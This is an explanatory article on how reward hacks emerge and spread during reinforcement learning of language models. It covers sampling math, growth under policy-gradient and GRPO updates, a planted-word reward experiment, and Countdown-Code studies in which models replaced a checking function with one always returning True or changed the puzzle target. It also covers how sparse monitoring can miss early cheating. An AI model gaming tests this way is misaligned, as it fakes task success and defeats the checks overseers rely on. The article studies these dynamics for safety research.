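# How exploration determines when exploits first appear during reinforcement learning

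## What reinforcement learning can and cannot strengthen

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other work whose results a program can check.

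The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. For example, user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing tests is a proxy for working code (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). A model can therefore earn reward through behavior that does not do the task as intended, which researchers call a reward hack or an exploit. Studies define hacks differently, so their rates of cheating are not directly comparable. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles inside small programs that the models could edit, and counted a hack whenever the program's test passed but the puzzle remained unsolved. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a broader definition. Its coding tasks let a model write the function that would test its code, and it counted a rigged test function as a hack even when the code was correct.

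Exploits often appear late in training and then spread fast. A model may show almost no cheating for many updates, then cheat in most of its attempts a few dozen updates later. This happens largely because the scoring can reward or penalize only what the model actually does.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The developers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. The agent had to steer into the lagoon and hit the targets by chance before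 the points it earned there could reinforce that behavior.

### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The model under training is therefore a probability distribution over what it may do in a given situation, which researchers call a policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. For a programming problem, it might be two pages of reasoning followed by the code.

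What happens to the rollouts depends on the algorithm. A common one is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of rollouts per task and scores each against its own group. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the sizes for one large run, in which the Chinese company of that name trained a reasoning model. Each training step took 32 questions. The policy produced 16 rollouts for each question, 512 in all, and a program checked the answers. The algorithm then computed an advantage for every rollout, meaning how much better it scored than the average for its question. For a group of G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

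A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Finally the algorithm changed the model's parameters so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage became more probable, and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less so. Then the cycle began again with the changed model. (Strictly, DeepSeek-AI sampled enough rollouts for 16 updates at a time, so the samples lagged a little behind the model.) The run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million rollouts.

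In this kind of training, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, including those that didn't contribute to the score. The score also doesn't reflect how the rollout earned it. A program that passes the tests gets a 1 whether it passes because it works or because the model rewrote the tests.

### A group of eight

Groups of eight are common in practice. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, for instance, sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 mathematics prompts at a time. Take a programming task that gives 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and let the exploit be rewriting the tests so that they always pass. The formula above gives these advantages for six possible groups:

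| The eight rollouts | Mean score | Honest pass | Exploit | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 honest passes, 5 failures | 0.375 | +1.29 | not sampled | −0.77 |
| 3 honest passes, 1 exploit, 4 failures | 0.5 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 exploit, 7 failures | 0.125 | not sampled | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 failures | 0 | not sampled | not sampled | 0 |
| 7 honest passes, 1 exploit | 1 | 0 | 0 | not sampled |
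| 8 exploits | 1 | not sampled | 0 | not sampled |

In the group with three honest passes and five failures, rewriting the tests would have earned the same reward as an honest pass. No rollout did this, so the update contains no term for it. When a rollout does rewrite the tests, it gets the same advantage as an honest pass in its group, and that advantage is much larger if every other rollout in the group fails.

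When all the scores in a group are equal, they have no effect on the model, because every score equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero (the formula divides zero by zero, and implementations guard against that). As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL penalty remains, an optional term that discourages the model from moving far from a reference model whatever the scores are. If a fraction p of attempts at a task succeed, by whatever route, a group of size G has equal scores with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) uses this formula to plan how many rollouts to run on a task. With eight rollouts, 92 percent of groups have equal scores when the success rate is 1 percent, compared with under 1 percent of groups when it is one half.

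Some developers discard groups in which every attempt gets the same score. The GRPO baseline in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) keeps sampling until it has 32 groups of eight attempts, each with at least two different scores. Its rewards also depend on how long an attempt runs and how it ends, so a group of eight successes can still have different scores and produce an update. A group of eight failures produces no update because every attempt gets zero.

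Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) demonstrated this limit in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a small language model a map of branches radiating from a center and asked for the path from the center to a named endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never sampled a correct path, and its success rate stayed at zero throughout training. Three other, more elaborate methods designed for situations with little reward also failed. On maps with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20 percent success, all four methods worked. The missing behavior in this experiment was an honest solution, but the same limit applies to an exploit, because training cannot reward a behavior the model never samples.

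Training can directly reinforce an exploit only when at least one rollout contains it and scores above its group's average. Before that happens, updates on other behavior can still make the exploit more or less likely, because the same parameters produce all of the model's behavior and the probabilities must sum to one. Zhu and colleagues show, for example, that penalizing a sampled token shifts probability toward the alternatives the model already favors. Prakash and Buvanesh got their model to solve the large maps after all by mixing suitable easier ones into the training set.

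Whether a behavior counts as "never sampled" depends on how many attempts were made. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model ordinarily gives some positive probability to every finite text its generation rules permit. Many of these texts, however, are so unlikely that no feasible number of samples would reveal them. A behavior's absence from a few samples is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot produce it. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, an agent failed 112 training tasks in all four of its preliminary trials, but in the first pass of training it had both successes and failures on 70 of them.

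### Learning from fixed examples

Supervised fine-tuning, which often precedes reinforcement learning, does not depend on what the model tries. Developers collect examples of good output from people or a stronger model and train the model to imitate them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns only from the result of each game. It compares supervised fine-tuning to watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a beginner seldom reaches.

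Imitation raises the probability of a cheat that appears in the examples, even in a model that would almost never have come up with it. A cheat that is missing from the examples gets no direct support, however well it would have scored, because imitation doesn't involve scoring the model's attempts. In discussing its boat-racing agent, OpenAI argued that an agent that learned from human play would try to finish the race, because nearly all human players do.

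### From the first sample to dominance

The starting model is the model as it enters reinforcement learning, after pretraining and any fine-tuning. An exploit's starting rate is the share of the starting model's rollouts that contain it. If this rate is low, training begins with a waiting period, during which the exploit stays too rare to notice. The takeoff is the fast rise that follows.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows an exploit going from rare to nearly universal in a small experiment. The company asked a one-billion-parameter model for short texts under explicit rules, such as avoiding commas, and added a hidden reward whenever a text contained the word "silver". At first the word hardly ever appeared, so the hidden reward gave the algorithm nothing to learn from. Then its frequency climbed from near zero to about half of all rollouts in roughly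 20 steps, and kept rising. The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of that halfway point and then fell back to zero. This is expected from the table above, because when almost no rollout or almost every rollout contains the word, most groups are uniform in that respect and lack the contrast that drives the update.

People who say that a model "started cheating" at some step may mean any of four events, and they can lie far apart.

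If an exploit starts out in 1 of every 5,000 rollouts and each step samples 512 rollouts, it will appear about once every ten steps. The first instance will therefore probably appear early in a long run, while the rate is still far too low for anyone to see a trend.

An exploit may appear before it is first reinforced, because an update directly reinforces only rollouts whose reward is above their group's average. If every other rollout in the group passes honestly, the exploit has an advantage of zero. A failed attempt, such as one that rewrites the wrong file and fails the tests, can have a negative advantage, in which case the update makes it rarer.

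How soon someone notices an exploit depends on how they monitor training. Suppose the exploit has reached 1 percent of rollouts, or about five per step, and a researcher reads 50 rollouts from each step. In about 60 percent of steps, the researcher will see no cheating, though the algorithm may already be reinforcing it. An automatic detector that reads every rollout could catch the first instance before any reinforcement. Someone who watches only the average reward may mistake the exploit for progress, since a successful exploit raises the average.

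An exploit becomes dominant when it appears in most rollouts. Deng and colleagues set the onset of hacking close to this point, at the first training step where at least half of the rollouts contain a hack. More generally, the onset is the first step at which the exploit's rate passes a stated threshold. The threshold has to be reported with the onset, because in a run like Prime Intellect's, using 5 percent instead of 50 could put the onset more than a dozen steps earlier without any change in the model's behavior.

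## How rarity turns into delay and then takeoff

Before anyone notices an exploit, it has to turn up in a rollout, and then its rate has to grow from a tiny value to a noticeable one. Both stages take longer when the starting rate is lower. How much longer depends on the number of rollouts per step and on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

### The wait for a first sample

Suppose that a share p of the model's rollouts contain the exploit, and that each training step samples N rollouts independently. A single rollout lacks the exploit with probability 1 − p, and all N lack it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that a step contains at least one exploit is therefore

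1 − (1 − p)^N

If each rollout has a probability p = 1/10,000 of containing the exploit and each step samples N = 1,024 rollouts, the chance of seeing the exploit in a given step is about 10 percent, so it first appears after about 10 steps on average. If p is one in a million, the chance per step is about 0.1 percent and the average wait is 977 steps. For small p, the average wait is close to 1/(pN) steps, or 1/p rollouts. Individual runs vary a lot. When p is one in a million, half of all runs would contain the exploit within 677 steps, but one run in twenty would go more than 2,900 steps without it.

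The wait depends on how probable the behavior is, and the number of alternatives matters only insofar as it affects that probability. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test called ColorButton, in which a language model presses three colored buttons in a row and only one of 18 possible sequences earns a reward. When the rewarded sequence was green-blue-red, which the model already produced 60 percent of the time, GRPO with groups of 16 raised its success to 100 percent within eight updates. When the rewarded sequence was red-red-green, even groups of 256 never contained it, and success stayed at zero. The model strongly favored green-blue-red and red-blue-green. If it had pressed buttons at random, the chance of missing red-red-green 256 times in a row would have been less than one in a million.

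The sequence may still have been possible in the second run, even though it never appeared. If each of the eight updates used one group, the model made 2,048 attempts. A behavior with a true rate of 0.15 percent would be missing from that many attempts about 5 percent of the time.

The formula also treats p as fixed until the exploit appears, and training on other behavior can change it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often the algorithm updates the model on a task without having sampled some rare way of succeeding at it. If a share s of rollouts succeed by any route and a share p succeed by the rare one, a group of size G does this with probability

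(1 − p)^G − (s − p)^G − (1 − s)^G

If half of all rollouts on a task succeed and 1 in 1,000 contains an exploit, about 98 percent of groups of eight produce an update but contain no exploit. Plyusov and colleagues show that, in a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions, such updates can lower the probability of successful actions that were not sampled, even while the total probability of success rises. Because the scoring counts an exploit as a success, training on honest successes could make the exploit rarer before the model ever tries it. Each time the exploit's probability halves, the average wait for it to appear doubles.

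### Growth after the first sample

When an exploit appears and earns an above-average score, it becomes slightly more likely, so the next appearance tends to come sooner. Suppose each appearance multiplies the exploit's odds, p/(1 − p), by a factor k. While the exploit is rare, the gaps between appearances shrink by the same factor, so the total wait before takeoff is about k/(k − 1) times the wait for the first appearance. That is twice the first wait if k is 2 and 21 times if k is 1.05. In the second case, nearly all of the wait comes after the exploit has first appeared.

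To see what determines this growth, take the simplest possible case, in which the exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Let the exploit's probability depend on a single parameter θ through the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Here θ is the logarithm of the odds, and the slope of the curve is dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

The average reward in this setting is just p. The plain policy gradient, the oldest and simplest algorithm of this family, moves θ in the direction that raises the average reward, at a speed proportional to the slope. If η is the learning rate and t counts training steps, then

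dθ/dt = η p(1 − p)

and, by the chain rule,

dp/dt = (dp/dθ)(dθ/dt) = η p²(1 − p)²

When an exploit is rare, its probability p grows at a rate close to ηp², so an exploit that is ten times rarer grows a hundred times more slowly. One factor of p comes from the sigmoid, because a given change in θ barely moves a probability near zero. The other comes from sampling, because a behavior that appears in few rollouts contributes little to each update.

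In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found the same p²(1 − p)² term in a small problem with two situations and two actions. They traced the additional factor of p to the policy generating its own training data. In their experiments, learning often stalled for long stretches, but the stalls disappeared when they trained the same model by supervised learning or let a uniformly random policy choose the actions.

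While p is small, the equation dp/dt = ηp² has the solution

p(t) = p₀/(1 − ηp₀t)

where p₀ is the starting rate. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(ηp₀). The approximation breaks down shortly before that, as p becomes large, so 1/(ηp₀) is a good estimate of the wait. An exploit ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when the exploit is rare, so the division enlarges the update. In a very large group the result is

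dθ/dt = η √(p(1 − p))

dp/dt = η (p(1 − p))^(3/2)

and the wait is near 2/(η√p₀). An exploit now has to be a hundred times rarer to take ten times as long.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain the difference by showing that each algorithm performs gradient ascent on a different function of the success probability p. The plain policy gradient maximizes p itself, while GRPO maximizes approximately 2·arcsin(√p), which is much steeper near zero. For a single task, all these functions have their maximum at p = 1, so the choice of function affects how long training takes to get there but not where it ends.

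They add that dividing by the variance, the square of the standard deviation, would make the algorithm climb approximately the log odds. In the one-parameter case the log odds are θ, which then rises at a constant speed. The result is logistic growth, the curve biologists use for a population spreading into limited space:

dp/dt = η p(1 − p)

The wait is near ln(1/p₀)/η. Making the exploit ten times rarer only adds about 2.3/η steps, however rare it was to begin with.

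Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared these two kinds of growth directly in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Their learner played a coin-matching game against an opponent who chose heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails from then on. By the time the opponent switched, the learner had almost stopped choosing tails. The plain policy gradient was slow to return to tails, while Hedge, an algorithm with logistic growth, adapted quickly. Both algorithms received the payoffs of all actions in every round, including those they had not chosen, so a rare action grows slowly under the plain policy gradient even when the learner doesn't need to sample it to know its payoff.

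### Rare exploits in small groups

The square-root formula for GRPO assumes a group large enough for its scores to reflect the exploit's true rate. If the exploit appears in 1 of 10,000 rollouts, a group of eight nearly always contains none and very rarely contains one.

The expected update is easy to work out in this case. A group of size G contains exactly one exploit with probability of about Gp. The exploit's advantage in that group is √(G − 1), which for eight rollouts is 2.65. Averaged over the G rollouts, the group pushes θ up by √(G − 1)/G. Multiplying this by the probability Gp gives an expected update of

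p√(G − 1)

which is proportional to p again. The wait is therefore near 1/(η√(G − 1)p₀). Dividing by the standard deviation makes growth faster by a constant factor, but as long as the exploit is much rarer than one per group, a tenfold drop in its starting rate still means a tenfold wait.

The table shows how many steps an exploit takes to reach 50 percent of rollouts when the learning rate η is 1. For other learning rates, the number of steps is the table's value divided by η.

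| Starting rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight | Logistic growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 44 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 387 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 | 3,791 | 9.2 |

The same η produces steps of different sizes in different algorithms, so only the two GRPO columns can be compared. For an exploit that starts at 0.01 percent, the wait with groups of eight is about 19 times longer than the square-root formula predicts.

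The finite-group formula in Davis and Recht covers any algorithm that weights each rollout by its own reward and the number of successes among the others in its group. As p approaches zero, only the weight for a lone success still matters. That weight is a constant, so these algorithms also have the 1/p₀ wait.

Finding the exploit and amplifying it both take time proportional to 1/p₀, so making the exploit rarer lengthens both by the same factor. Which one takes longer depends on how much each appearance adds to θ, which in GRPO is about η√(G − 1)/N.

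Some algorithms move the 1/p₀ wait from the number of updates into the sampling for each update. Rejection sampling, in which developers train the model only on its successful attempts, follows the gradient of ln p and needs a number of updates that grows only with ln(1/p₀). But if the algorithm keeps sampling until it has B successes, each update takes about B/p rollouts. Much the same happens when developers discard groups with equal scores and sample replacements. If the exploit is the only thing that ever scores, every remaining group contains it, so takeoff comes after few updates, but collecting enough groups for the first update may take a very long time. For such runs, the number of rollouts is a better measure of the delay than the number of steps.

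Another remedy is to change the gradient by shrinking the updates that come from rare, below-average actions, as Mei and Osband (2026) do in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them 1, 5 and 94 percent of the time. Even with exact gradients, the plain policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to get away from the second-best action. Each action's parameter moves at a speed equal to its probability times its advantage, so the second-best action, which starts out five times as common as the best, pulls ahead early. Once it dominates, the average reward is near 0.9 and the best action's advantage is only about 0.1. With the modified gradient, the policy escapes much faster.

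They correctly describe the resulting wait as logarithmic in the ratio between the dominant action's starting probability and the best action's, but their bound also divides by the combined starting probability of all actions other than the dominant one. The theorem requires the best action to make up at least a fixed fraction of that remainder, so the remainder must shrink as the best action becomes rarer. The bound then grows at least as fast as 1/p₀. The method removes a trap that arises when several actions compete, but the theorem does not guarantee a short wait for an action that starts out rare.

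### Why the curve is flat and then steep

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is V = p(1 − p). The three growth speeds are ηV² for the plain policy gradient, ηV^(3/2) for GRPO with large groups, and ηV for logistic growth. All three are close to zero when the exploit is rare, peak when it appears in half of the rollouts, and fall back toward zero as it spreads to nearly all of them.

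Under the plain policy gradient, the exploit's rate takes half of the wait to double, 90 percent of it to grow tenfold, and 99 percent to grow a hundredfold. An exploit that starts at 0.1 percent is still at about 1 percent when nine-tenths of the wait is over. On a plot with a linear scale, the curve stays near zero for almost the whole wait and then rises sharply, even though the same equation holds throughout and nothing in the training has changed.

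Logistic growth also looks flat at first, because a very small number stays small through several doublings, but its takeoff is less abrupt. Starting from 0.1 percent, the climb from 5 to 50 percent takes 43 percent of the total time to reach 50 percent under logistic growth, 13 percent under GRPO with large groups, and 2 percent under the plain policy gradient.

In all of these equations, the speed at which an exploit's rate changes depends on the current rate, not on how the exploit reached it. Two exploits with the same reward and learning rate but different starting rates therefore follow the same curve, with the initially rarer one rising later but just as steeply.

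Real training departs from these equations in several ways. A language model has billions of shared parameters, so learning one thing disturbs others. In the two-situation problem in Schaul and colleagues, progress in one situation slowed or even reversed progress in the other. Honest attempts usually earn some reward too, which shrinks the exploit's advantage and slows its growth. Reward size also matters with the plain policy gradient, where an exploit worth 0.1 more than the alternative takes ten times as long to take off as one worth 1 more. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes this difference if nothing else affects the score.

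The equations also use averages and ignore random variation, which is a poor approximation while the exploit appears only once every few steps. The takeoff can come sooner if the exploit happens to be sampled several times close together early on, or later if it happens not to be sampled for a while.

The training software also affects how quickly a rare exploit grows. Most language-model developers use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and so can speed up growth where gradients are small. Clipping limits growth. In an example from *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, part of the documentation for Prime Intellect's training software, a token in a successful rollout gets no further reinforcement from that rollout once its probability has risen by 20 percent. The software also runs sampling and training in parallel. According to a later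 version of the documentation, the rollouts for each step come from a model at least one update old, which adds a short lag.

### Six planted words

Prime Intellect's experiment with hidden rewards for particular words comes close to the simple case in the equations. The exploit is to include one word, so a program can detect it without error. The company trained its small model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for the stated task and a hidden score for the word, which the prompt never mentioned.

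To study rarity, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest, without the formatting rules it used in its other experiments. It picked six words by trial and error, from ones that suit such a story to ones that don't, and rewarded each in a separate run. The starting rates and the onset at a threshold of 50 percent were:

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
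| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The rarer the word, the later the onset, as the theory predicts. However, the differences between the rarest words are less certain than they look. All six starting rates are, after rounding, whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured them on 640 stories, though it does not say so. In that case, "ocean" appeared three times, "copper" twice and "Tuesday" once. A single appearance in 640 stories is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004 and 0.9 percent, so "Tuesday" may not have been the rarest of the three. Prime Intellect also gives only one figure per word, with no spread across repeated runs.

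With that caution, we can compare how long the word took to appear with how long it took to spread. Prime Intellect's *End-to-End Training Run*, a guide to its training service, defines the batch size as the number of rollouts per step. If 0.16 percent of rollouts contain "Tuesday", a batch of 128 has an 18 percent chance of containing it at least once, and the word should first appear within about six steps on average. It took more than 100 steps to reach half of the stories, so most of that time seems to have been slow growth after its first appearance. If the word first appeared after about five steps and reached half of the stories after about 100, each appearance raised its odds by roughly 5 percent.

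This inference is weakest for "Tuesday", because it relies on what was probably a single occurrence. If the true rate were 0.01 percent, the first sample alone would take 78 steps on average. "Copper" and "ocean" give firmer support. Even at the low end of their plausible starting rates, their first samples would take about 21 and 8 steps, and they reached 50 percent at steps 45 and 44.

Prime Intellect interprets its table differently, describing the relationship as log-linear above a starting rate of about 1 percent, with each doubling of the rate saving three to five steps. Below 1 percent, it writes, the relationship flattens because an early "search" phase dominates. The figures do not clearly show this flattening. Each halving of the starting rate adds about three steps from "forgotten" to "midnight" and about 15 from "midnight" to "ocean". From "copper" to "Tuesday", a single halving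 adds more than 55. Only "copper" and "ocean" are close together, and their rates may differ by one story in 640.

The next table compares the results with the three growth laws. The learning rate η that fits a real model is unknown, so each column uses the value that matches the result for "midnight".

| Rewarded word | Observed | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | Logistic growth |
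| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | more than 100 | 165 | 58 | 28 |
| Copper | 45 | 83 | 41 | 25 |
| Ocean | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

No column matches the observed waits for every word. Logistic growth predicts the right wait for "forgotten" but much too short a wait for the three rarest words. The plain policy gradient predicts too long a wait for "copper" and too short a wait for "forgotten". The observed waits grow more than logarithmically as the words get rarer, but five usable points are too few to identify the law, and three of them have very uncertain starting rates.

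By default, the company's software subtracts the group's average from each reward and does not divide by the standard deviation, according to Prime Intellect's documentation. The company does not state whether the experiment used that default, but if it did, the plain policy gradient is the natural starting point. The experiment's learning rate does match the default of 0.0001 in Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*.

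Another default could explain why logistic growth fits the more common words better. Prime Intellect removes rollouts with zero advantage before training, and its later documentation describes a loss averaged only over the remaining rollouts. A batch with one useful group then produces about as large an update as a batch full of them. As long as nearly every batch contains the word, θ rises at a roughly constant speed, which is logistic growth. Once the word is rarer than about one in 128 rollouts, or 0.8 percent, some batches contain none and growth slows. The results in the table do bend somewhere between 0.5 and 1.6 percent. This explanation is a conjecture, since the documentation may not describe the version used in the experiment. The effect also looks too small to explain the full wait for "Tuesday".

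The words also differed in how much the stories had to change to include them. When the company rewarded "Tuesday", nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up by 20 and "seven" by 12. The model had moved toward a different kind of story, where a weekday makes sense. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a copper key fits easily into a forest tale. A word that requires a new kind of story may well take longer to spread than its starting rate alone would suggest.

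Prime Intellect divides the spread of "silver" in its rule-based writing tasks into three phases: a baseline phase with the word almost absent, the fast ramp of roughly 20 steps, and liftoff, in which the word stays above one half. (The difficulty of the visible task and the wording of the prompt both shifted the timing.)

In every run that developed the exploit, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked when 34 to 58 percent of the texts contained the word. Prime Intellect presents this as the mechanism behind the takeoff. The peak is consistent with the equations, in which growth is fastest at the same point, but it is weak evidence for them. A yes-or-no reward varies most when about half of the texts earn it, so any exploit that goes from rare to universal will produce such a peak, whatever causes it to spread. The peak also gives no early warning, because about half of the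 texts already contain the word by then.

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", meaning no starting rate is too low for training to amplify the exploit. Its data support this down to 0.16 percent, the lowest rate it tested. In theory the claim holds for any rate above zero, provided that other updates don't push the exploit down and training can go on indefinitely, but real runs are finite. Suppose a word started in 1 of every 100,000 stories and everything else stayed the same. If we extrapolate from the roughly 100 steps for "Tuesday", growth to 50 percent would take about 180 steps if it were logistic, 1,250 under the square-root law and 16,000 under the 1/p₀ law. With 128 rollouts per step, the word would take about 780 steps on average just to appear once, nearly eight times the length of the company's runs.

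## What the starting model brings

Writing the word "Tuesday" is an unusually simple exploit, because every language model knows the word and can write it. But to rewrite a test file, a model must know that it can change the tests, have the skill to change them without breaking the program, and do so in some of its rollouts instead of working on the problem. These three requirements are knowledge, ability and inclination. Inclination here means only how often a model tries an exploit that it knows about and could carry out, whatever the reason.

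Pretraining supplies much of the knowledge and ability, since the text includes a great deal of code and discussion of testing tools. Fine-tuning can add to both, and it also shapes what a model does by default. Suppose a model tries to rewrite the tests in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts and one attempt in ten works. Then only 1 in 10,000 rollouts contains a working exploit and earns the reward for it. Trying ten times as often would raise that rate to 1 in 1,000, and so would succeeding on every attempt. The rate of working exploits alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model lacks the ability to exploit the tests or the tendency to try.

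Some exploits seem to require no inclination to cheat. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on coding exploits and searched the reasoning behind its successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early point in the fine-tuning, 35 of 56 exploits came from reasoning without any such word. Later, only 32 of 192 did. The early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning leading to code that happened to exploit the checker. More complicated exploits tended to appear later, perhaps because they are harder to find by accident. The study used supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning would reward accidental and deliberate exploits equally.

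### A few cheats in the fine-tuning data

Khalifa and colleagues used the arithmetic puzzles in *Countdown-Code* to test how fine-tuning prepares a model to cheat. Each puzzle gives a few numbers and a target, and the model must reach the target using every number exactly once with the four basic operations. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and another with the function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both, so it can either solve the puzzle or cheat by replacing the checking function with one that accepts anything or changing the target to a number it can reach. The model was rewarded for passing the test, with an additional basic reward for formatting.

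Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight off-the-shelf models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen series. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated without any encouragement when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter data this way, but this filter cannot remove cheats that pass the test, and about 1.2 percent of the remaining examples, roughly 190, were cheats.

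After this fine-tuning, the previously honest models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but most then started to, many within 100 steps. The cheating rate peaked at 80 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, stayed below 20 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, and stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's claim that all the models learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps contradicts its own result for Llama 3.1 8B. At least for Qwen2.5-7B, the cheats in the fine-tuning data caused the change. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning, its cheating rate stayed near zero through the same reinforcement learning.

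Two models with starting cheating rates of "nearly zero" can both look honest in a quick test before training, even if one cheats far more often than the other. Suppose a fine-tuned model cheated exactly as often as its examples, in 1.2 percent of rollouts. If each training step covered 32 puzzles with eight rollouts each, as the published settings suggest, about three rollouts per step would contain a cheat. A model that cheated in 1 of 100,000 rollouts would produce one cheat every 390 steps on average, and the runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

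### How many examples, and of what

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the more resistant small models had simply encountered too few cheats. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. To raise the percentage, they replaced honest examples with cheats and kept everything else the same.

In all three models, cheating rose earliest with 10 or 20 percent contamination and latest with 5 percent. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of cheats affected only the timing, since every version ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time. For the two Qwen models, it also affected the final cheating rate. With 5 percent contamination, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent, while the more contaminated versions of both reached 45 to 52 percent.

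If more examples mean a higher starting rate, the theory predicts the later onset at 5 percent. It does not predict the different final levels, because in the simple equations a lower starting rate only delays an exploit. Either the runs ended before the slower versions caught up, or the honest solutions learned from the rest of the data kept competing with the exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheats is what matters. Their experiment cannot quite establish this, because each set had 2,000 examples, so raising the proportion from 5 to 10 to 20 percent also raised the number of cheats from 100 to 200 to 400. Comparing it with the earlier experiment gives stronger evidence. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20 percent cheating after fine-tuning on roughly 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80 percent after only 100 cheats among 2,000. However, the larger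 set also gave the model much more practice at solving the puzzles, which may have limited cheating as much as the dilution did.

Qwen2.5-3B was one of the two models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and it cheated on about 60 percent of puzzles in the final evaluation. After fine-tuning on the 5 percent set, which contained 100 cheats and 1,900 honest solutions, it leveled off at 19 percent, so the examples seem to have reduced its cheating. The honest solutions may have made the model better at the puzzles or made its own usual cheat rarer.

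The 3B model's preferred cheat differed from the one in the examples. Khalifa and colleagues compared this model with Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to cheat only after fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, the 3B model tried several combinations, failed to reach 57, and settled on 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175. It then changed the target to 175 without changing the checking function. The 7B model replaced the checking function with one that always returns "True" and left the answer blank.

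When the models always chose their most probable token, the 3B model cheated only by changing the target, and the 7B model only by changing the test file. The o4-mini examples had shown tampering with the checking function, so the 7B model had apparently learned that technique from them as well as a general tendency to cheat. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training route. Still, the result makes sense in terms of exploration. A model that has just failed to reach 57 already has an expression with the wrong value, and changing one number in the file would make the test pass. Without examples, a model probably makes that small departure from an honest attempt far more often than it decides to rewrite the checker, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever working exploit appears first and most often.

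### Knowledge from documents and from prompts

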